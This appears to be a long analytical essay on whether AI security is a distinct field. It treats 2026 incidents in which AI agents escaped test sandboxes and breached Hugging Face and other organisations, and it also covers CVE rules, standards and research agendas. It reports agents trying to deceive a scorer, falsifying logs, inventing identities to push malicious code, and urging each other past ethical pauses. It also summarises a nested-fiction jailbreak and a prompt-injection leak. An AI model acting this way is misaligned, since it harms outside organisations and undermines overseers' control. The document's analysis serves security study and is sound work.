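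Hostile software isn't new. Anderson designed his reference monitor to defend against it, and the Slammer worm spread without anyone controlling it. But a worm repeats steps its author wrote, and defenders who get a copy can work out what it will do. The agents of July 2026 found flaws nobody had known about, and no person chose their targets.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In a technical report published in August 2026, OpenAI describes how its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, during a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must produce a working attack that retrieves a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without Internet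 access. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. Many of the tasks were impossible under that rule, because not every flaw allows an attack. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

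Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the test used the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents executed commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

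Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to check their records and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal answers. OpenAI had never installed such a check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks. Claims about what the agents wanted rest mainly on the reasoning these models write out before they act.

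This conclusion differs from the first public account. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still calls looking up solutions a primary driver but adds that many agents continued the attack days after they had the right flag. If Wijk and colleagues are right, keeping the answers off the Internet would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

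Their inquiry was limited to six days at OpenAI. The company decided which dates they could study and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, and they write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. Because the records were so long, they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do much of the reading.

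### What OpenAI repaired

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the Internet. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity brought down the internal service that supplied their software packages. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the flaw it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, the agents reached the Internet again through a different flaw.

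OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. It then shut down the research model and made or began the changes in the table.

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| The sandboxes depended on a shared service that could reach the Internet | OpenAI removed the service from the sandboxes and is putting risky work in virtual machines behind two independent network barriers |
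| No monitor read the agents' reasoning during this test | Monitors must now cover all training by reward and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools |
| Staff saw warnings but let the tests continue | The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
| Training had rewarded agents for getting round obstacles | New training rewards agents for reporting a broken task or stopping, and teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions |

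OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. But OpenAI improved the monitors with knowledge of this incident, so they may do worse on the next one.

### AISI and Anthropic

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, in which AISI was comparing two simulated networks it uses to test models' hacking skills. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in general, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent.

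That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The term fits an agent that fulfills a request in a way its owner never intended.

AISI had deliberately allowed Internet access so that agents could download tools, so this was not a sandbox escape. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules, but agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert, on 28 July, and found no resulting harm. It is adding finer network controls, monitoring during the test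 and checks that each task has a permitted solution.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company found the incidents among more than 141,000 test runs, according to Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). The earliest dated from April. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and reports that all three operated on the mistaken assumption that they were still in a simulation.

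Anthropic suspended its hacking tests on 23 July. By the start of September it had also paused some training, strengthened its security procedures and reorganised, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

### The case for an ordinary security failure

A defender of the layer view can explain most of this without mentioning AI. Anthropic blamed a "configuration error" that gave its models Internet access, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026). OpenAI's sandboxes shared a service and its password, and the agents entered Hugging Face partly with credentials that Hugging Face users had left in public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the warnings that OpenAI missed. IANS's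 *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, finds gaps in monitoring and governance.

All of these problems are old and have known remedies. OpenAI writes that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever". Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and replaced stolen credentials before anyone had traced the attack to OpenAI, and it didn't need to understand the agents' goals to do so.

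The best objection to the layer view is that OpenAI already had isolation, and after it repaired one flaw, the agents found another within days. A defender of the view could reply that a large package service was a poor choice of boundary, far from the small monitor that Anderson wanted. OpenAI eventually removed the service from the sandboxes, which is an ordinary repair and probably a good one. But the agents had the service because they needed software packages for their work, so the channel that let them do harm was also useful, as outgoing mail was for the office assistant.

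### When training becomes a security question

The view that AI security is a separate domain starts from the fact that nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company considers the intrusion as much a failure of alignment as of security.

OpenAI's evidence for this comes from reward-based training. In one task, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the page had no way to set it. The agent gained full control of its virtual computer, changed the time there and received a reward. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing became more common over part of a training run that contributed to the research model. A mistake in a training exercise had therefore taught the model that breaking out of its assigned tools could earn a reward.

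An unsolvable task gives a persistent agent a reason to search its surroundings, so whoever writes the tasks now affects the security of the network. Here, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no model had solved. The faulty prompts in AISI's test also support this. Security teams don't normally check whether a test question has an answer, but in this case they would have had reason to.

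All three organisations had asked their agents to hack something, which is a fair reason not to expect the same behaviour from an office assistant, and AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. But the social media task had nothing to do with hacking, and neither did a task in May that asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't open. That agent tried to break into the package service to reach the files, and failed. An office worker could easily give an AI assistant a similar task by asking it to summarise a document that it has no permission to read.

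The instructions and software around a model also affect how often it attacks. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold under the conditions of its commercial products. Because the model itself didn't change, this supports the layer view's emphasis on the whole system. However, a single agent started the main message board and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials, so a company that launches tens of thousands of agents could still have a problem at a hundredth of the original rate.

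The agents also influenced each other. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. This is close to a prompt injection, except that the untrusted text came from another agent in the same test, so a filter for outside attacks would not have checked it.

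### Is the agent like a dishonest employee?

Security departments already deal with insider threats, which are employees or contractors who misuse the access that comes with their jobs, for example by copying a customer list before leaving. Companies limit what each person can access, keep logs, and separate duties so that the clerk who enters a payment can't also approve it. They also rely on the prospect of dismissal and prosecution.

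The comparison with employees fits well at first. In May, OpenAI's agents built a message board without exploiting a flaw, using an account that OpenAI had given them for installing software. They resemble an employee who breaks rules to meet a sales target more than one who wants revenge or money. Limiting their access would have restricted them as it restricts people, and unusual activity in the logs led OpenAI and AISI to investigate.

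Logs have to be out of the insider's reach, though. The agents did a lot of research into how to falsify records of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsified entries in about 7% of the records they examined. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may concern different records. Either way, someone other than the agent should keep a copy of the logs, an old safeguard that also applies to accountants and their books.

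Separation of duties also worked at least once, because a second person, the maintainer, had the power to refuse the malicious code and did so. The agent responded by inventing more people. AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

If the second reviewer is another AI agent, the protection may be weaker than it looks. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a harmful action 10% of the time. Both miss it 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they are copies of one model and miss the same actions. The Hugging Face case gives some reason to worry. Of 533 agents that were on the board well before the attack, more than 90% joined in, although some others refused and wrote that it was unethical. When GPT-5.6 Sol read the records for Wijk and colleagues, it often adopted the viewpoint of the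 agent it was supposed to assess. However, OpenAI reports that its own reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested.

Shutting down one agent leaves its discoveries available to other agents, whereas dismissing a dishonest employee usually removes the threat. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. In AISI's test, too, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had created.

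The agents also moved fast, going from running code on one Hugging Face worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, partly over a weekend. An investigation that waits until Monday would start too late, which explains OpenAI's 30-minute rule. Skilled human intruders can move quickly too, but few companies have hundreds of employees who might all start attacking at once.

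The law can deter the company that runs an agent, but not the agent itself, which has no salary or liberty to lose. Even the prospect of failing their own tasks didn't always restrain the agents that Wijk and colleagues describe. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs because the results would help the others cheat.

A developer has a large advantage over an employer because it can test a model thousands of times, retrain it, replace every copy, and read the reasoning that comes before an action. In the July incident, the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on that text. If so, training a model to stop writing down its bad plans might remove the developer's best warning without stopping the plans.

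## Do reporting, standards and security teams treat AI as a separate matter?

Cybersecurity has institutions for recording flaws, deciding which rules apply and assigning repairs. In recent years, most of them have had to decide whether AI fits their existing procedures. Their decisions are useful evidence because they concern actual reports and products, though some of the people deciding also have commercial interests.

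### What a CVE entry requires

A CVE entry gives a flaw a number so that researchers, vendors and customers can refer to it unambiguously. Hundreds of organisations may assign these numbers, many of them companies that cover their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that somebody can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. They also describe vulnerabilities more broadly as conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". An entry must name at least one affected product, give the type of flaw, include a written description and link to a public source.

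One rule, which covers AI by name, bars organisations from deciding whether a flaw gets a number based solely on the type of technology, such as cloud computing or machine learning. On paper, then, the programme treats AI as a new layer of cybersecurity.

Several other rules suit AI surprisingly well. A flaw can have a number even if nobody has a fix for it, so it doesn't matter that models are hard to repair. Insecure default settings count as vulnerabilities, which seems to cover model servers that don't ask for a password. If an organisation can't decide after an honest effort, it should assign a number anyway so that people can at least discuss the problem.

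Counting flaws is harder. Under the rules, organisations should give separate numbers to flaws that can be fixed independently. A programmer can usually tell whether two overflows need separate fixes, but nobody can tell whether two injections in different words need separate retraining, so they may be two flaws or one. When in doubt, organisations should assign a single number, which would put many attacks under one entry.

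The rules also bear on whether an entry for the office assistant should name the model or the mail program. Some products are vulnerable because they use another product's functions. If those functions can be used securely, each product that uses them insecurely gets its own entry. If they cannot, one entry covers all the affected products.

Under this provision, the numbering for language models depends on whether anyone can contain them. An assistant that only summarises mail and forwards some of it could use a fixed plan, as CaMeL does. If its maker instead lets the model choose tool calls after reading strangers' mail, the maker has passed up a secure option and the product should get its own entry. Nobody yet has a secure design for an assistant told to "deal with my mail", so the rule would seem to call for a single entry covering all products of this kind, which no vendor could close.

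### A leak and a jailbreak

The people who handle reports have found some AI flaws easy to record. In February 2025 the catalogue gained an entry for GitLab, software that programmers use to store code and track their work. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a work item that only certain people may read. The record, CVE-2024-3303, appears in GCVE's *CWE 1427* and lists the affected versions and the ones that fix the flaw, 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. An administrator could handle it like any other flaw, by checking a version number and installing an update, without needing to know whether GitLab had changed the model or the code around it.

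Two months later the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled reports of software flaws since 1988, published a note on two jailbreaks that worked against chatbots from several companies. In one, the user asked the chatbot to imagine a fictional scenario, then a second scenario inside the first where its usual restrictions did not apply. A customer has no update to install against such a jailbreak. The chatbot gives the forbidden answer to the person who asked for it, so no third party's data has leaked.

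OpenAI (2025) classes jailbreaks and hallucinations as safety issues to be reported through separate channels, so the jailbreak would not get a CVE number under the company's policy for its own products. Similarly, under the CVE Program's general rules, behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, and neither should a way round a detector, unless the product explicitly claims to detect that particular pattern. No careful developer would promise that a model refuses every possible wording of a request for bomb instructions, although training it to refuse such requests could arguably count as a claim of this kind.

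Companies that pay outsiders to report flaws make almost the same distinction. In October 2025, Google opened a separate reward programme for AI flaws, offering money for attacks that make an assistant change someone else's account or send out their private data. It excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report them through the product itself. Microsoft's reward programme for Copilot excludes prompt injections that affect only the attacker. That exclusion does not cover EchoLeak, because its victim was an employee who had only asked Copilot a question.

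So the technique matters less than who is harmed. The same sentence could earn a reward if it arrives in an email from a stranger, but not if the user types it. This fits the view that a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection, and it supports treating AI products like other products.

However, a reporting system that rejects jailbreaks can handle AI flaws with the old procedures partly because it has excluded the flaws that don't fit them. Jailbreaks can have victims too, such as a company hit by ransomware that a jailbroken model helped to write. But that company may have no connection with the model's developer, and vulnerability reporting was never meant for harm that people cause with a tool that does what they want.

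OpenAI also generally assigns no CVE number to flaws on its own servers. It fixed ShadowLeak there in August 2025, and under the policy it published that November, the flaw would probably get no number. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a number even though customers had nothing to install. This difference has little to do with AI, because cloud companies have long disagreed about whether a number is useful when customers can't act on it. The CVE Program clearly allows such entries, since it has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services.

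### Whether the flaw is in the model

By October 2025, a CVE Program working group had drafted a playbook on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers. The draft mainly covered prompt injection and the unsafe loading of model files. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves, according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025).

NVIDIA, which makes chips for running AI models and publishes its own models, makes the same argument about model theft. An attacker can sometimes copy a model's behaviour, or even recover part of its weights, by sending it many queries. NVIDIA says the cause is almost always unrestricted queries or overly detailed answers. On this account, the model is working normally, and the weakness is in the application's access controls and output handling.

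That position suits companies that publish models, because the CVE entries then go to other companies' products. It is also practical, since a customer can update an application but can seldom do anything about the model inside it. But the argument is weak for prompt injection. MITRE's general catalogue of weakness types now has an entry for it, CWE-1427, alongside those for SQL injection and cross-site scripting. The short definition attributes the flaw to the way a product builds its prompts, but the longer description, in CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, adds that there is "often no way for the model to differentiate" malicious instructions from legitimate ones. Building the prompt better may therefore not fix the flaw, whereas the entry for SQL injection can simply recommend prepared statements.

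The CVE catalogue was not designed to separate AI flaws from others, so anyone studying AI flaws has to sort the entries first. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) built a system of AI agents to sort entries from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain and attacks on models. Existing procedures should work well for an unsafe model file, which is a supply chain flaw, but attacks on models are a harder test of whether the catalogue is ready for AI.

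A single entry also describes a chain of failures poorly. EchoLeak's record classifies the whole chain as injection, so a defender reading it would have little idea that a link filter and a Teams service were also involved. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July 2026, Saeed Abbasi of Qualys asked for records that show how flaws combine into an attack. Most of the forum was about people using AI to find bugs in ordinary software, but such records would also help with AI products.

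Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA, which funds the CVE programme, said in April 2026 that AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "should be better represented" in it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

### When many products share a flaw

Dozens of products may use the same model, so a flaw reported in one may exist in all of them. People usually report such flaws to a single vendor, if at all, and the other vendors may never find out. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes FLARE-AI, a platform intended to fix this. Anyone can use its form to send a report of an AI flaw to developers, government agencies or VINCE, the system CERT/CC already uses to coordinate reports about ordinary software. CERT/CC can then contact the affected companies and assign a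 CVE number.

Many programs use the same libraries, so shared flaws are an old problem, and CERT/CC's remedy is also old. CERT/CC's disclosure guidance lists common difficulties and marks the kinds of system each one affects. The five kinds are AI, web applications, mobile applications, Internet-connected devices and traditional computers. One difficulty is that analysts can often observe little of what happens inside a system while they test it, which is true of sealed devices as well as hosted language models.

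Carnegie Mellon set up a separate team for AI incidents in 2023, the first in the world according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* (2024). The team works alongside CERT/CC, and both review the reports that reach VINCE from FLARE-AI. Its leader, Lauren McIlvenny, expects the two fields to merge, as security merged with industrial control systems and cloud computing. She wants AI researchers to come into security, "learn what they can and change it where it needs to be changed". This is a version of the layer view that allows for a lot of change.

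An earlier workshop reached much the same position. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked security staff, AI red-teamers, researchers and lawyers how far standard processes could handle AI flaws and what prevented people from sharing information about them. The resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), recommended that organisations experiment with extending existing processes to AI, but warned that many AI flaws don't fit the usual sequence, in which a vendor patches a flaw and closes the report on it.

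Others want a second reporting system. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee) proposes a procedure modelled on vulnerability disclosure that would also cover model flaws that aren't security vulnerabilities. A model that rates equally qualified job applicants differently because of their names has such a flaw, even if nobody has attacked it. The proposal includes fuller published descriptions of what a model is for, and an independent panel to settle disputes about whether a behaviour is a flaw.

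Sven Cattell also runs the AI Village at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. In August 2024 the village had several hundred people test an open language model, and the *Hackers' Almanack* that DEF CON published the following February harshly criticized AI red-teaming. In it, Cattell complained that the public can't properly test a model when its developers have documented its purpose only in fragments. The almanack called for something like the CVE system for AI.

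His complaint matters because the CVE Program defines a vulnerability as something that allows a security policy to be violated, so there has to be a policy first. For most software the policy is obvious. No company wants strangers to read its database, which is also why the GitLab case was easy to record. It is much less obvious what a model may say to its own user, and somebody has to write that policy before a tester can report a breach of it. The separate-domain view is stronger here than it is for data leaks, but the problem is the lack of a clear specification, which software engineers have always had trouble getting too.

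### Do standards and laws extend old rules?

Official standards for AI mostly reuse older material and add to it, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reuses the most. Its catalogue SP 800-53 contains more than a thousand security controls, such as limits on what each account may do and requirements to keep logs. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for AI. An overlay is a selection of controls from the catalogue, with guidance on applying them to one kind of system. The planned overlays cover generative assistants, single agents, groups of agents, predictive models and the work of AI developers. An overlay for the office assistant could show how the existing control on least privilege applies to tool calls.

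NIST's December 2025 draft Cyber AI Profile applies the same method to the Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes that companies use to plan their security. Its three parts cover securing AI systems, defending with AI and resisting attacks that use AI. They nearly match the three senses of AI security that Schneier distinguishes. Attacks that use AI normally have a human attacker, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without one.

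ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, separated ordinary security from AI security most explicitly. Its 2023 framework for AI has three layers of advice: ordinary security practices for the computers and networks on which AI runs, practices specific to AI, and practices for particular industries such as energy and health. This arrangement implies that a company needs the ordinary practices first and that they won't be enough.

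The European standards body ETSI published its security baseline for AI, TS 104 223, in April 2025, based on a British government code of practice. ETSI justifies a separate document by listing risks that set AI apart from other software, including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. Yet many of the 13 principles, such as those on securing the infrastructure and the supply chain, would suit any software. Under one provision, developers should treat a major update like a new model and test its security again, which reflects the difference between retraining and patching.

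Article 15 of the EU AI Act goes further than these documents because it is law. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance, and requires "technical solutions to address AI specific vulnerabilities" where appropriate. It names several, including poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err. Prompt injection isn't on the list, although the general requirement should cover it. The named attacks come mostly from the earlier period of AI security, when researchers worried about attacks such as putting tape on stop signs to make image classifiers misread them.

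Article 15 also applies only to high-risk systems. These include systems that rank job applicants, but generally not ordinary office assistants. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

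A second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets general security requirements for digital products. A high-risk AI product that meets them also counts as meeting the cybersecurity rules in Article 15, provided its maker declares that the protection reaches the level Article 15 demands. A company can therefore go through one assessment instead of two. But the assessment must cover AI-specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning, so an assessor who knows only ordinary software couldn't complete it.

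AI looks more separate in catalogues of attacks, but this is weak evidence that AI security is a separate discipline. OWASP publishes its list for language models apart from its list for web applications. It also has separate lists for the interfaces programs use to exchange data and for mobile applications, and mobile security is still considered part of cybersecurity. MITRE's ATLAS describes attacks on AI in a format borrowed from ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attackers' methods, but MITRE also put prompt injection into its general catalogue of weaknesses.

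### Who should do the work?

Before ChatGPT was released, Lukas Bieringer and colleagues interviewed 15 industry practitioners about attacks on machine learning for *Industrial Practitioners' Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022). They had the practitioners draw their systems and mark where an attacker might strike. Many practitioners mixed attacks on models with ordinary security problems, which Bieringer and colleagues regarded as a confusion that could leave companies exposed. The practitioners also thought about the whole workflow, from data collection to finished product, while most academic research at the time examined a model by itself. This broader view is still useful, since EchoLeak depended on how Microsoft had connected a model to other systems.

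Newer figures concern readiness more than understanding. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly in the coming year, but only 37% had a process for checking the security of AI tools before using them. In many companies, the choice between an AI security team and the existing security team is probably still theoretical, because neither is checking these tools.

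Anusha Sinha and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red-teaming is a specialised evolution of ordinary cyber red-teaming and that the two kinds of team should merge. AI red teams could adopt ordinary teams' formal rules of engagement, their practice of imitating realistic attackers and their tradition of building reusable tools. Ordinary teams would have to learn that AI fails in new ways and often contains bugs that nobody can patch, which changes what a client should fix first and when a tester should disclose a flaw.

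Gekker and colleagues make a similar case for mixed teams. When an organisation considers how an agent might attack the computers it runs on, machine-learning experts alone tend to produce threat models too abstract to act on, while security specialists alone may miss how the threat will change as models improve. The paper also explains that existing controls fit agents badly because companies are used to many users with few permissions and a few trusted staff with many, whereas an agent can have a trusted employee's permissions and exist in thousands of copies.

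None of this determines which department should be in charge, and neither does the largest recent survey on responsibility. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. The survey defined responsibility by who is able to reduce a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen. The experts assigned the most responsibility for AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and they considered users and the general public the most vulnerable.

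This result fits some security cases better than others. Microsoft's customers had no power over EchoLeak, for example, but a company that buys an office assistant may be able to decide whether the assistant can search the salary files. The study covers 24 risks, including unemployment and environmental harm, and its conclusion is about AI risks in general. It doesn't show whether the security department or a new AI team should approve the office assistant.

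Attacks by AI are also hard to sort into the experts' categories. Saeri and colleagues have one category for people who use AI for cyberattacks or weapons, and another for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, which could cause harm through misuse, misaligned goals or accident. They acknowledge that the two overlap. The intrusion into Hugging Face would belong mainly in the second category, although it was also a cyberattack.

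### How "AI Security Priorities" was made

The agenda by Gekker and colleagues is the most direct attempt to say what a field of AI security should do. Researchers from RAND and Irregular began with interviews, for which they invited 30 people and got five. The interviews helped them to draw up 60 possible projects. They then held a workshop for 14 experts, half of them from industry, who proposed further projects and scored each one for importance. Seven other experts estimated the effort required, and the researchers searched public sources for work already under way. They calculated cost-effectiveness as

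importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

so that a project gains from being easy and from having few people at work on it. The table shows some of the 18 areas they selected, with the scores from the paper's appendix.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.9 | 0.18 |
| Government intelligence on threats for AI companies | 46.8 | 0.14 |
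| Frameworks for what agents may do | 46.0 | 0.03 |
| Hardware that protects models and data in use | 42.7 | 0.02 |
| Ways to assess and audit AI companies and systems | 36.8 | 1.74 |
| Risk management for agents | 33.1 | 0.84 |
| Threat models for AI that attacks its host | 29.1 | 0.65 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 18.0 | 1.27 |
| Common terminology | 15.2 | 0.51 |
| Public collection of guides and training materials | 8.8 | 2.29 |

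The order of the top projects means very little. Participants scored importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the descriptions in the scoring guide. If one participant changed a single score from 4 to 5, the average of 14 people would rise by 90/14, or about 6.4 points, while the gap between first and third place is only 0.9 points. The researchers warn that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings and that small groups make the results sensitive to individual judgement. The two measures also give very different results, since the most cost-effective project is one that the experts considered fairly unimportant.

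The claim that AI security is more than an extension of cybersecurity comes from the paper's introduction. Nobody asked the participants whether it is a separate field, and the projects only partly support the claim. Sharing intelligence, vetting staff, auditing companies and writing incident plans are established security practices that AI companies have yet to adopt fully. The newer projects mostly concern agents. They include deciding what agents may do, managing their risks over time and preparing for one that attacks its host. None of the 18 areas is devoted to prompt injection, although several would help against it.

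The paper discloses its contributors' commercial interests in unusual detail. Two of them founded and own shares in Irregular, which sells red-teaming, evaluations and audits. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another contributor co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that sells tools for overseeing agents. Audits and red-teaming specifications have the second- and third-highest cost-effectiveness scores in the appendix, and Irregular could profit from both.

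Several facts weigh against dismissing the ranking for that reason. Workshop participants scored importance, and the top projects on the two measures, a government deterrence strategy and a free public collection of materials, would bring Irregular little direct business. RAND also showed its reviewers the disclosure and told them to check whether the method favoured anyone with a financial interest. The invitations probably introduced a subtler bias because they went out through professional networks, and people with careers in AI security are likely to think the field has a lot to do.

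### Who profits from which answer

Security vendors have commercial interests on both sides of this dispute. Companies that sell prompt-inspection products, such as NeuralTrust, benefit if AI needs its own defences, while vendors of ordinary security, such as Thales and Kodem, benefit if customers can protect AI with those vendors' existing products.

Some companies benefit when existing security procedures are extended to AI flaws. HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes for other companies. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets want vulnerability management methods adapted to AI, which would give HackerOne more reports to handle. Palo Alto Networks sells both conventional and AI security, so it also has reason to want the two joined. Its *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for new AI vulnerability standards within established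 frameworks such as CVE.

Model developers have a different interest, because a narrow definition of a vulnerability keeps the list of flaws in their own products short. OpenAI can assign CVE numbers for its products, and it wrote the policy that excludes jailbreaks and most flaws on its servers. There are respectable reasons for both exclusions, and Google and Microsoft treat jailbreaks in much the same way. But OpenAI still has a conflict of interest, because it decides what counts as a flaw and a long list would embarrass it.

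This conflict of interest is older than AI. Under the CVE rules, the organisation with the most appropriate scope decides first whether a flaw gets a number. This is often the product's own maker, because it knows the product best. If the maker refuses a number for a flaw that is already public, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a higher authority in the programme has to decide. If the flaw is not yet public, a researcher who disagrees with the maker has to use the dispute procedure, and may first have to argue that a model's behaviour can be a flaw at all.
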